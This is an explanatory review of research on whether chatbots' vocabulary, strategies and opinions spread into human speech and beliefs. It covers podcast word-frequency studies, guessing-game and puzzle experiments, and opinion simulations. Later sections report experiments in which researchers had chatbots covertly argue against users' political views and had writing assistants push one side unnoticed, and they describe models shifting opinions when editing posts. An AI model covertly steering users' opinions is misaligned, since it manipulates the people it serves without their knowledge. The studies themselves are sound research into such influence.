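Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Economists developed this method for policies that affect a single place. To study California's tobacco control programme, for example, they compared California with a weighted mix of other states where smoking had previously followed a similar trend. Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with a weighted mix of other words whose use had previously followed a similar trend.

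They considered only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" changes the frequency of both. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose frequency had been closest to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. The control is a weighted average of these words,

control(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀(t),

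where y₁(t) is the frequency of the first control word in month t and w₁ is its weight. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to one. The researchers chose the weights that made the control match "delve" as closely as possible before the release.

Most of the weights came out as zero. The control for "delve" is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", and six other words make up the rest. None of them is close in meaning to "delve". The method only assumes that, since this mix tracked "delve" for six years, it would have kept tracking it if ChatGPT had never been released.

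### "Delve" rose in some podcasts and later fell

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control in two periods, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
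| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology podcasts. Education and business podcasts show a weaker rise, and the general sample and sports podcasts show no clear change. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people who talk about science and technology may see the most model-written text, which would explain this order. But the intervals overlap so much that the true differences between categories could be small.

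Even the clearest rise in speech is tiny compared with the one in scientific writing. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent in biomedical abstracts in 2024 as its earlier trend predicted, whereas "delve" in science podcasts was 1.44 times as frequent as its control. If scientists' unaided writing changed about as much as podcasters' speech, nearly all of the jump in abstracts came from direct use of models rather than from scientists picking up the word. This supports estimates of model use that rely on rare words. It gives less support to the newest estimates, which rely on words so common that a small change in human habits could skew the results.

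### Could the rise in "delve" be chance?

No mix of words predicts another word perfectly, so "delve" would have drifted away from its control to some extent even without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues used a placebo test to find out how much drift is normal. They took each of the 100 control words in turn, pretended that it was the word ChatGPT favoured, and built a control for it from the others. For every word, they then calculated

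mean squared gap after the release / mean squared gap before the release.

A high ratio means that a word followed its control closely until the release and then diverged from it. The ratio for "delve" was 4.2, and none of the 100 placebo words had a higher one. The p-value is the word's rank divided by the total number of words, which gives 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value the test can produce.

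The researchers also tried other ways of building the control. When they dropped the rules about meaning and ChatGPT's preferences and used the 100 words with the closest earlier frequencies, the p-value was 0.05. When they kept the rules but used a fixed formula for the weights, it was 0.04. With only ten control words, "delve" again ranked first, but ranking first out of 11 gives a p-value of 0.09. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular mix of words, though the evidence is weaker in some of these versions.

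### The 36 words that ChatGPT favours most

A rise in a single word could still be due to chance, especially if the word became famous because its use rose. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 3,535 words and checked how the result varied with each word's GPT score, their measure of how much ChatGPT increases a word's use when it edits text. The 36 words in the top 1% by this score include "meticulous", "showcase", "boast" and "innovative".

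For each word, they took the gap between its frequency and its control's, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a line that could bend at ChatGPT's release:

gap(t) = a + bt before the release,

gap(t) = a + bt + c(t − T) after the release,

where T is the release date. A positive c means that the word started to gain on its control faster than before. Of the 36 words, 28 had a positive c, and for 13 of these the 95% interval excluded zero. The other eight had a negative c, two of them with an interval that excluded zero.

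The average c was 0.030, so these words gained about 7% a year on their controls compared with their earlier trend, or roughly 11% over 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word peaked about 50% above its control, but this exaggerates the typical change because it is measured at each word's highest point.

To see whether 0.030 is unusual, the researchers shuffled the GPT scores among the 3,535 words and averaged c over the 36 words that landed in the top 1%. In 1,000 shuffles, the average rarely exceeded 0.013. Leaving out "delve" lowered the real figure only slightly, to 0.027. This is stronger evidence than the rise in "delve" alone, because a general change in podcast vocabulary would not obviously affect the words ChatGPT favours more than other words.

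People seem to have picked up some of the words that ChatGPT overuses, but the words it underuses most did not become rarer in speech. In scientific abstracts, by contrast, the underused words "is" and "are" have become less common.

For the placebo test, the researchers measured c over the 18 months after each of 28 earlier dates, with every window ending before the real release. The average c for the 36 words was 0.0004, compared with 0.033 at the real date (a slightly simpler calculation than the one that gave 0.030). The real date again ranked first, which gives a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034. The test is weaker than one with 28 independent dates, because windows that start a month apart share almost all of their data, and all 28 together contain only two or three separate 18-month periods.

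### Why did people stop saying "delve"?

The gap between "delve" and its control peaked around mid-2024, about when OpenAI made GPT-4o free. As in scientific abstracts, the later fall could come from newer models or from people avoiding the word. Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers, told New Rules Media that many people no longer use "delve" because they don't want to be accused of sounding like an algorithm.

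If people just heard and read the word less, its use should return to the old level, but if they avoided it, its use could fall lower. All five estimates for the most recent months are below zero, which points to avoidance, but only the general sample's interval excludes zero. In science and technology podcasts, where the rise was clearest, use of the word may only have returned to its old level.

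The largest falls are also hard to explain as speakers adopting "delve" and later avoiding it, because these falls occurred in sports podcasts and the general sample, where use of the word had never clearly risen. Speakers there may have learned to avoid a word they had not picked up. Or the control may have become unreliable, since it uses patterns from before November 2022 to predict speech more than three years later.

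"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's early favourites. If "delve" had fallen mainly because people encountered it less often, these words should probably have fallen too. They are less notorious than "delve", so the pattern fits better with speakers deliberately avoiding that word. But GPT-5 also dropped "delve" more completely than the other three, which may explain part of the difference.

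James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that counting words is the right method at this stage. He expects models' vocabulary to become harder to tell from people's as the models mature, so researchers may have to study sentence structure and how speakers present ideas.

### A smaller study of the same shows

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. The sample contains 22.1 million words, and the podcasts include EconTalk and Lex Fridman's show. Each podcast contributed the same number of episodes to both periods. This guards against a change in the mix of speakers, which new kinds of podcasts could have caused in the larger study.

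Anderson and colleagues began with 34 words that other research had linked to models, of which 20 occurred in the transcripts. Fourteen of the 20 became more common, but only five increases were statistically significant: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". They note that "align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. The other six words became less common, and the falls in "crucial" (25%) and "realm" (18%) were statistically significant.

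"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but the rise was not statistically significant because the word is so rare. The frequencies in the paper imply about 32 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards. "Boast" went from about 9 uses to 23. With numbers this small, one guest with a favourite word can change the result, and the test treats every use as independent even when one person repeats the word. Yakura and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it counts episodes, so ten uses in one conversation count once.

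Anderson and colleagues also checked 87 synonyms of the target words, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". About half rose in frequency and half fell, with no significant change overall. The 20 target words rose by a weighted average of about 23%. That average appears not to adjust for the later sample's larger word count. Recalculating it from the frequencies in the paper gives about 16%, which would still be unlikely by chance.

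The mix of speech in a sample can change even when the shows stay the same. Lex Fridman's episodes became longer, so his show supplies about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards. Words common on his show would become more frequent in the whole sample even if nobody's speech changed.

"Crucial" is among the words with the clearest positive change in Yakura and colleagues' data, but it fell significantly in the smaller sample. Both results could be correct, because the studies measure different things. Suppose that use of "crucial" had been falling by 10% a year relative to its control, and fell by only 5% a year after 2022. Its c would be positive even though its use was still falling. Differences between the podcasts could also explain the different results.

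Anderson and colleagues chose words that had become more common in academic writing since ChatGPT's release. They tested those words in speech, so the method isn't circular, but something other than ChatGPT could have made the words more popular in both writing and speech. The GPT score avoids this problem because it doesn't use word trends from after the release.

### Talks and speeches that may be scripted

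Academic talks show a similar pattern to podcasts. Geng and colleagues tracked eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive", in more than 1,000 talks and 30,000 abstracts from machine learning conferences. At one of them, ICML, the words became more common in both the talks and the abstracts of the same papers, but the increase was smaller in the talks. The researchers compared the increase with changes in groups of similarly frequent words to check that it was unusual. In the talks, it was 5.8 standard deviations above the average for those groups.

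Yakura and colleagues found the same pattern in 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions. "Delve" again moved further from its control than any placebo word did from its own. Use of "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also rose.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a conference speaker may be reading from notes or slides that a model helped to write. Even a speaker who prepares alone is likely to repeat phrases from the paper, which a model may have edited. The talks are therefore weaker evidence about people's own vocabulary than the podcasts are.

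Scripts are an even bigger problem in parliaments. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs*, the Labour MP Mike Reader describes "ChatGPT Bingo", a game in which Reader's team listens for signs that a model wrote a colleague's speech. One sign is the opening "I rise to speak", which PoliticsHome counted 601 times in the two houses of the UK Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same period of 2024 and 227 in 2023.

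The phrase dates back almost 200 years in the Commons, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. The comparison with 2024 is misleading because a general election that July kept Parliament from sitting for several weeks. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may prefer a formal opening even if they don't use a model. Still, the figure for 2025 is more than two and a half times the one for 2023, and Reader says that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT to draft speeches.

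The word "underscore" helps distinguish scripted from unscripted speech. TechRound reports a Pimlico Journal analysis in which "underscores" rose sharply in Commons speeches after ChatGPT's release. In unscripted podcasts, "underscore" was one of the two model-favoured words that clearly declined. If MPs had picked up the word themselves, podcasters would probably have done so too, so the difference suggests that models are writing some of the speeches.

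Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written documents instead of speeches. They needed realistic model-written examples to train their detector, and it is hard to get a model to imitate the traces of spontaneous speech that transcripts may contain. The detector flagged 2.1% of the most recent written statements in the UK Parliament and 6.5% of the most recent motions in Sweden's. These figures measure direct use of models, so they are little evidence of how politicians talk without a script.

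### What else could explain the podcast results?

The control words may exaggerate the rise in "delve". "Dose" makes up a fifth of the control for "delve", and people talked about vaccine doses much more in 2021 than in 2024. If "dose" became half as common after the release, the control would drop by 10% to 13%, and the true rise in "delve" would be 25% to 30% instead of 44%. Yakura and colleagues don't discuss this word, but their other results suggest that the control isn't creating the effect. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" became about 1.5 times as frequent per word spoken, even without comparison to a control.

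ChatGPT may also have changed how often people say the control words, as Yakura and colleagues concede. The 44% figure is too low if ChatGPT made those words more common, and too high if it made them less common.

A change in who appears on podcasts could also explain the rise. The study covers more than 38,000 shows, half of them with five episodes or fewer, so the speakers in 2024 were mostly different people from those in 2019. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most left the rise unchanged, which rules out a few eccentric hosts as the cause, but not a broad influx of academics or company founders. Such an influx is less plausible because it would have had to begin around ChatGPT's release. Anderson and colleagues' results also weaken this explanation, because their sample kept the same shows throughout, though many of the guests changed.

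Some scripted speech probably remains in both studies. Anderson and colleagues say they could not remove every advertisement or prepared question. Yakura and colleagues ran their classifier on only twelve and a half minutes from the middle of each episode, but their transcripts average 54 minutes and so appear to cover whole episodes. If a host read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT ("today we delve into the science of sleep") and then chatted freely for an hour, the episode would pass the filter and count as containing "delve".

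A small number of such introductions could produce the whole rise. At the frequency Anderson and colleagues found before 2022, roughly 2.6% of 54-minute episodes would contain "delve", so a 44% rise would add the word to about one more episode in 90. This calculation is rough because it combines two different samples. The researchers could test whether scripted text explains the rise by leaving out the first and last few minutes of each episode, along with any advertisements, and checking whether the rise remains.

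The speakers are not typical of the population either. Podcast hosts and guests have chosen to talk in public, and those on science and technology shows probably use new software more than most people do. Anderson and colleagues picked such shows to have the best chance of finding an early change. They doubt that their results apply to speech in general and expect that an analysis of rural sermons would find no noticeable change. Yakura and colleagues collected religious podcasts in an earlier round but dropped the category because only 16% of the episodes contained enough dialogue.

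### Did the words reach non-users?

Neither study recorded whether the speakers used a model, so a podcaster who says "meticulous" unprompted may have picked it up directly from ChatGPT.

Users alone could account for the rise. If half of the speakers on science and technology podcasts used ChatGPT and the other half didn't change, the users would have to say "delve" 88% more often to produce an overall rise of 44%. Anderson and colleagues found the word only about three times per million words before 2022, so each user would need to say it only a few more times a year on air. The same 44% could equally come from a smaller increase among users and some non-users picking up the word.

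The timing doesn't show whether the influence was direct or second-hand. When Yakura and colleagues tried different starting dates, the use of the 36 favoured words accelerated most from September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Second-hand influence would take time to build up, because people can't copy edited texts or chatbot users' new habits until those exist. But direct influence would also build up gradually as more people started using ChatGPT and existing users spent longer with it.

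Anderson and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require a long study that tracks changes in individual speakers' vocabulary, how much model output they encounter, and how much they use models themselves. Podcasts would suit this because many hosts have published hours of their own speech every month since before 2022. Among hosts who have never used a model, researchers could check whether vocabulary has changed more for those whose co-hosts use one.

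## Do habits learned from a model pass from person to person?

Podcast recordings show that some of the words ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in speech, but they don't show which speakers got them from a chatbot and which from another person. Second-hand influence takes at least two steps. One person picks up a habit from a model, and then another picks it up from them. Experiments can test both steps because researchers control who has contact with a machine. The main experiment on vocabulary tested only the first step, but another experiment tested both with a puzzle-solving strategy.

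### From a model to a person

To test whether people pick up words from a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. The 496 participants played a guessing game with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures, chatted with the chatbot to work out which one it was referring to, and then described that picture aloud.

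The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". They chose at random which set of words each participant's chatbot would use. If people whose chatbot used "mug" later say "mug" more often than people whose chatbot used "cup", the chatbot caused the difference.

After the game, participants spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and then described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, compared with 61% and 17% during the game, so the preference had faded only a little. When participants later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants (3%) had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

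The 35-point gap is larger than the change in any one person's habits, because it compares people whose chatbots pushed them in opposite directions. No group played without a chatbot, but if the two pushes were equally strong, people without one would have used each word about 40% of the time, and the chatbot raised that to 58%.

The effect also seems weaker when people stop to think. The chatbot's word made up about 72% of spoken uses of either word, compared with 63% of deliberate choices.

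The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether anyone still preferred "mug" the next day. Participants also described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game. Some may have kept a word because it had worked in the game, and might have gone back to their usual word at home. Both words in each pair were familiar and equally formal, unlike "delve" and "explore", so people may have had less reason to resist switching. Most importantly, every participant talked to the chatbot directly, so the experiment shows how users acquire a model's words but doesn't test whether non-users pick them up.

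Yakura and colleagues note that the effect is about as large as the one other researchers have found when two people talk to each other. A user's friend might therefore pick up the word from the user, but more weakly. The chatbot used its word 100 percentage points more often than the alternative, and the user then used it 35 points more often. If a friend responded to the user in the same proportion, the friend's gap would be 35% of 35, or 12 points, and the next person's would be 4. This rough extrapolation suggests that a word people merely echo will die out after a few steps unless they also hear it from many others or from the model itself.

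Users can carry over more than single words. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants discussed a social issue with a chatbot and then with another person. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used more agreeable expressions with their human partner. The study is small, but the partners were exposed to the habit.

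### From one person to the next

The best evidence that people pass on what they learned from a machine comes from an experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, where each link added to or subtracted from their score. A player who always avoids losses can earn at most 2,000 points. Accepting three losses of 50 points at the start opens up links worth 400 points each, which raises the maximum to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

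People rarely find this strategy because they avoid the early losses. A program that learned by trial and error found it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. The program was not a language model, and it could show people the strategy only through its moves.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first-generation players were machines, while the other 15 populations were entirely human. Each participant in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and tried the same networks themselves. They then solved new networks for the next generation to watch. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

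Only the second generation could learn from a machine directly. From the third generation on, every teacher was human, so any use of the machines' strategy was second-hand influence.

In nine of the 15 mixed populations, the strategy lasted to the final generation. In the other six, people learned it at first, but it later disappeared. Among the 600 participants in the all-human populations, one person discovered the strategy and four others later learned it.

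The mixed populations outscored the human ones by 405 points in the second generation and by 229 in the fifth. The later figure is uncertain (95% interval 72 to 407), but it suggests that more than half of the advantage remained after three rounds of copying between people, a loss of about 17% per round. By comparison, the echoed word in the extrapolation above loses 65% at each step.

Many participants also seem to have understood the strategy. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% described accepting losses on purpose when the researchers asked how they had played. Their successors never saw these written answers, so they must have worked out the strategy from the moves.

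### Why did the strategy last?

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on human culture if it meets three conditions. It must be hard for people to make on their own, since otherwise the machine adds nothing. It must be easy enough for people to learn and pass on. And people must be able to see that it works better than what they already do.

The researchers designed the puzzle to meet all three. In pilot versions, participants either found the strategy without help or couldn't learn it at all, and the final version falls between these extremes. The result of nine populations out of 15 therefore indicates what can happen in favourable conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often people keep ideas that come from machines.

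The strategy probably spread largely because participants could see how well each teacher had scored. When participants chose a teacher, 86.7% picked the highest scorer on offer, and in the second generation of the mixed populations 90% picked a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation with simple computer agents in place of people. A good strategy failed to spread or last when agents could not identify high performers, when luck distorted the scores, or when the strategy was hard to pass on.

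A word like "delve" is easy to pass on, but nobody gets a score for saying it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people adopt such words because the words sound articulate. That perceived advantage can vanish once people associate the words with chatbots, and using them may then make the speaker look worse.

Opinions also differ from the puzzle strategy because no score shows who is right about a topic like gun control. People may instead copy friends, people they admire, or whatever the majority seems to think. Opinions could spread less than the strategy did, because nothing visibly rewards the better one, or more, because a false or harmful opinion can survive when nobody sees it fail. The puzzle experiment can't show which is more likely.

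### What do simulated networks add?

In the puzzle experiment, each person learned from one teacher. Outside the experiment, people hear from many others, which researchers have mostly studied in simulations. A simulation shows what would happen if people followed certain rules, so its accuracy depends on how well those rules describe real behavior.

Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who each use one of two synonyms and have about six neighbours. At each step, a random speaker copies the word of a random neighbour. Once in 200 steps, the speaker instead picks a word without copying, with a 10% chance of choosing the favoured one. The researchers then added a hub, representing a chatbot, which always uses the favoured word and is linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The word became much more common than when an ordinary speaker with six neighbours always used it, and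 it also spread among speakers with no link to the hub.

This outcome depends heavily on how often speakers start afresh. A rough calculation from the same rules suggests that a hub in contact with 2% of speakers would raise the word's share from 10% to about 40%. If speakers started afresh ten times as often, the share would reach only about 15%. Nobody has measured how often real speakers start afresh with words like "delve". The simulated speakers also never avoid a word, and the hub's preference never changes, whereas OpenAI's later models stopped favouring "delve".

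*How trust networks shape students' opinions* (Bu, Melatos and Evans, 2025) simulates classes of students judging how good an AI tool is. Some students use the tool and learn from their own scores, while the others avoid it and learn only from their classmates' beliefs. In the simulation, students move towards the beliefs of classmates they trust and away from those of classmates they distrust.

In simulated classes of ten where everyone trusted everyone, all the students reached the right answer. Those who avoided the tool usually reached it sooner, because they averaged several classmates' views instead of reacting to each noisy score. In classes where everyone distrusted everyone, only 1,479 of 9,000 students got the right answer, and five of those had avoided the tool. A single student who stubbornly held a wrong view could keep even a trusting class from ever settling on an answer.

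The belief in these simulations was about the tool's quality, not about any opinion in its output. The results still point to a measurement problem. If non-users move towards a model's view when they hear it from friends and away from it when they hear it from opponents, the average change could be close to zero even though many people changed their minds.

A model can also influence a network by editing what people write to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Most of the models' edits shifted the opinion in a consistent direction. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

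The researchers then built a mathematical model of what such edits would do over time. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and in each round it becomes

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion read,

where s is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed position of its own. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's position is 0.8, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there. The first edits turn 0.5 into 0.53. Readers shift slightly, write their next posts from their new position, and the AI moves those posts again. With s = 0.2, opinions settle at 0.586, so the total shift is almost three times the size of the first edit.

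With s = 0.5, they settle at 0.527, and the network does not amplify the bias. Whether small biases grow therefore depends on how firmly people hold their original views. Tsirtsis and colleagues again found that the network could amplify the bias when they ran simulations on data from a real social network. These simulations did not assume that the AI edits everybody's posts, but they still assumed that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's own words.

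The make-up of a group may matter too. In another simulation, reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral model had a considerably stronger effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, probably because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views.

### Three friends and one chatbot

Repetition can make a model's claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time about a certain kind of medical question. Someone who never uses chatbots asks three friends whether a claim of this kind is true, and all three say yes.

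If the listener had no view beforehand, the odds start at 1 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time says yes to a true claim four times as often as to a false one, so one such answer raises the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent answers of that quality would raise them to

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1,

which is a probability of 98.5%. But if all three friends asked the same chatbot and repeated what it told them, the listener has heard one answer three times. The odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. The listener thinks the chance of error is 1.5% when it is 20%, although none of the friends has lied.

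One friend who judged the claim unaided would help more than any number of repetitions. Even if that friend is right only 70% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. This raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Real cases usually fall between full independence and pure repetition. A chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, and some friends will check an answer or reject it because it conflicts with what they know.

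In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for news stories that carry an AI verdict of true or false. In their mathematical model, people judge a story one after another, and each person sees the AI's verdict and all earlier judgements. If the AI is at least as accurate as a person's own impression, a perfectly rational person follows the AI regardless of that impression. Their judgement then gives the next person no new information, so everyone after them follows the AI too. An outside observer who treats these judgements as independent grows more confident with each one, even though the evidence stays the same.

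If people trust their own impressions more than the AI, the first few people can still overrule it. When people's impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd corrects a mistaken AI in 62% of cases, while a crowd that defers to the AI from the start never corrects it. However, people who rely on themselves also overturn some of the AI's correct verdicts.

Real people defer to AI less than the rational people in the model do. Lu and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which 480 groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn, two thirds of them with an AI verdict. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions about 51.5%, so rational participants would always have followed the AI. When participants saw the verdict after forming an impression, they gave it on average about half as much weight as that impression, and as much as they gave to three or four earlier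 participants. About a fifth of them gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression.

When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its verdict reached the correct consensus well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups without an AI. Agreement among real people therefore reflects some independent judgement, but less than the number of people suggests. Every participant in the AI groups saw the verdict directly. The non-user in the example above is more like the outside observer in the mathematical model, and the experiment had no such observer, so its data can't show how often people mistake repetition for independent support.

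In further simulations, Lu and colleagues gave each person an AI prediction whose errors were independent of the others', and the crowd recovered much of the lost accuracy. Friends who ask different chatbots might come slightly closer to having independent errors, but probably not by much. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar biases when they edited posts, so different chatbots may well make the same mistake.

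### Offloaded beliefs and avoided words

How long a friend keeps repeating a chatbot's answer, whether for one evening or for years, depends on what the friend does with it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines "belief offloading" as letting an AI system form or maintain a belief for you. For example, someone who supports a policy because a chatbot's answer favored it has offloaded the belief. Asking the chatbot for the arguments and then deciding hands over only the research.

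Guingrich and colleagues set out three conditions for this. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, reason with it or act on it, and keep it afterwards. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot to help word a message to a romantic partner about the partner's behaviour, and the chatbot adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of this, and from then on views the relationship as one in which the partner doesn't respect them.

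They argue that these beliefs could spread even if only a minority offload them, because friends and acquaintances influence each other's thoughts and actions, and some changes sweep through a group before half its members have adopted them. Both points are plausible, but the studies they cite concern emotion regulation and social contagion in isolated villages, not beliefs from a chatbot. They offer no new data and list the spread of offloaded beliefs through social networks as an open question.

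Their definition also covers only people who use the AI. Someone who hears the belief from a friend has had no interaction with the AI, and can ask the friend for reasons or disagree. The belief spreads further only if the friend persuades them in the ordinary way. A minority of users could still spread a belief to others, but this doesn't follow from offloading alone.

People's avoidance of "delve" shows that habits users pick up from a model do not always keep spreading. Yakura and colleagues link this avoidance to how word choice signals authenticity and which group a speaker belongs to. People could also start to avoid a stock argument or a way of structuring an answer if enough of them recognised it as typical of chatbots.

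However, people can deliberately avoid a model's habits only if they recognise them. In the guessing game, 97% of participants missed the chatbot's word pattern even though it came up in every round. Opinions are even harder to trace, because people held most of them before chatbots existed and a friend who repeats one rarely says where it came from. People may therefore resist a model's most conspicuous habits and pass on the ones they don't notice. If so, the decline of a notorious word is weak evidence that less recognisable habits, or beliefs, have stopped spreading.

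## Are readers and conversation partners of AI users influenced in turn?

A user can pass on a model's opinion by writing with its help, or by adopting the opinion and later repeating it in conversation. Spread through conversation therefore depends on how much models change their users' views.

### How far do models move their own users?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this under fairly ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform, let registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Its instructions allowed one or two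 sentences of this, at most once per conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

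The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group during the eight weeks, although the researchers had picked a topic that comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had been exposed to the argument, the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to the platform.

The effect was small only partly because some people in the covert group never heard the intended argument. Being in that group raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably only weakly persuasive. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

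The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants answered the survey immediately after it, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. An earlier test on the same platform gives a rough idea. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which spoke favourably of it to some of them. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later.

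These figures give a rough idea of how small a second-hand effect could be. If it is one third of the first-hand effect, roughly what the guessing game with chatbots suggested for words, the friends of people in the covert group would shift by about 0.011 standard deviations. The standard error in this experiment was 0.018, so a study of the same size would almost certainly miss that effect. The friends of people who had the open conversation would shift by 0.12, which is much easier to detect. But one third is a guess based on vocabulary, and the researchers surveyed only the users, not their friends.

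### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Models can shift users' views further when they help them write about the topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

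People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue, in a given sentence, for the position its suggestions supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant's suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant's suggestions, only 30% said they were unbalanced.

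A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people and found that writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, so the effect extends to questions on which many people have firm views.

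For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 writers as they watched replays of their own AI-assisted writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they wanted to say, and writers then developed those ideas in their own words. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished text if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Readers can therefore encounter a model's ideas in sentences that a person typed, which an AI detector would be unlikely to flag.

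Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion", and their account of it includes the people who later read what users write. They paid 500 people to read the posts and label the opinion in each sentence, but did not ask these readers for their own views on social media.

### How readers see people who write with AI

The largest study of readers is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its first three experiments, 2,939 writers in the UK gave their views on political proposals, and 11,091 readers judged the resulting texts.

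In the main experiment, each of 1,501 writers rated their agreement with a proposal, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

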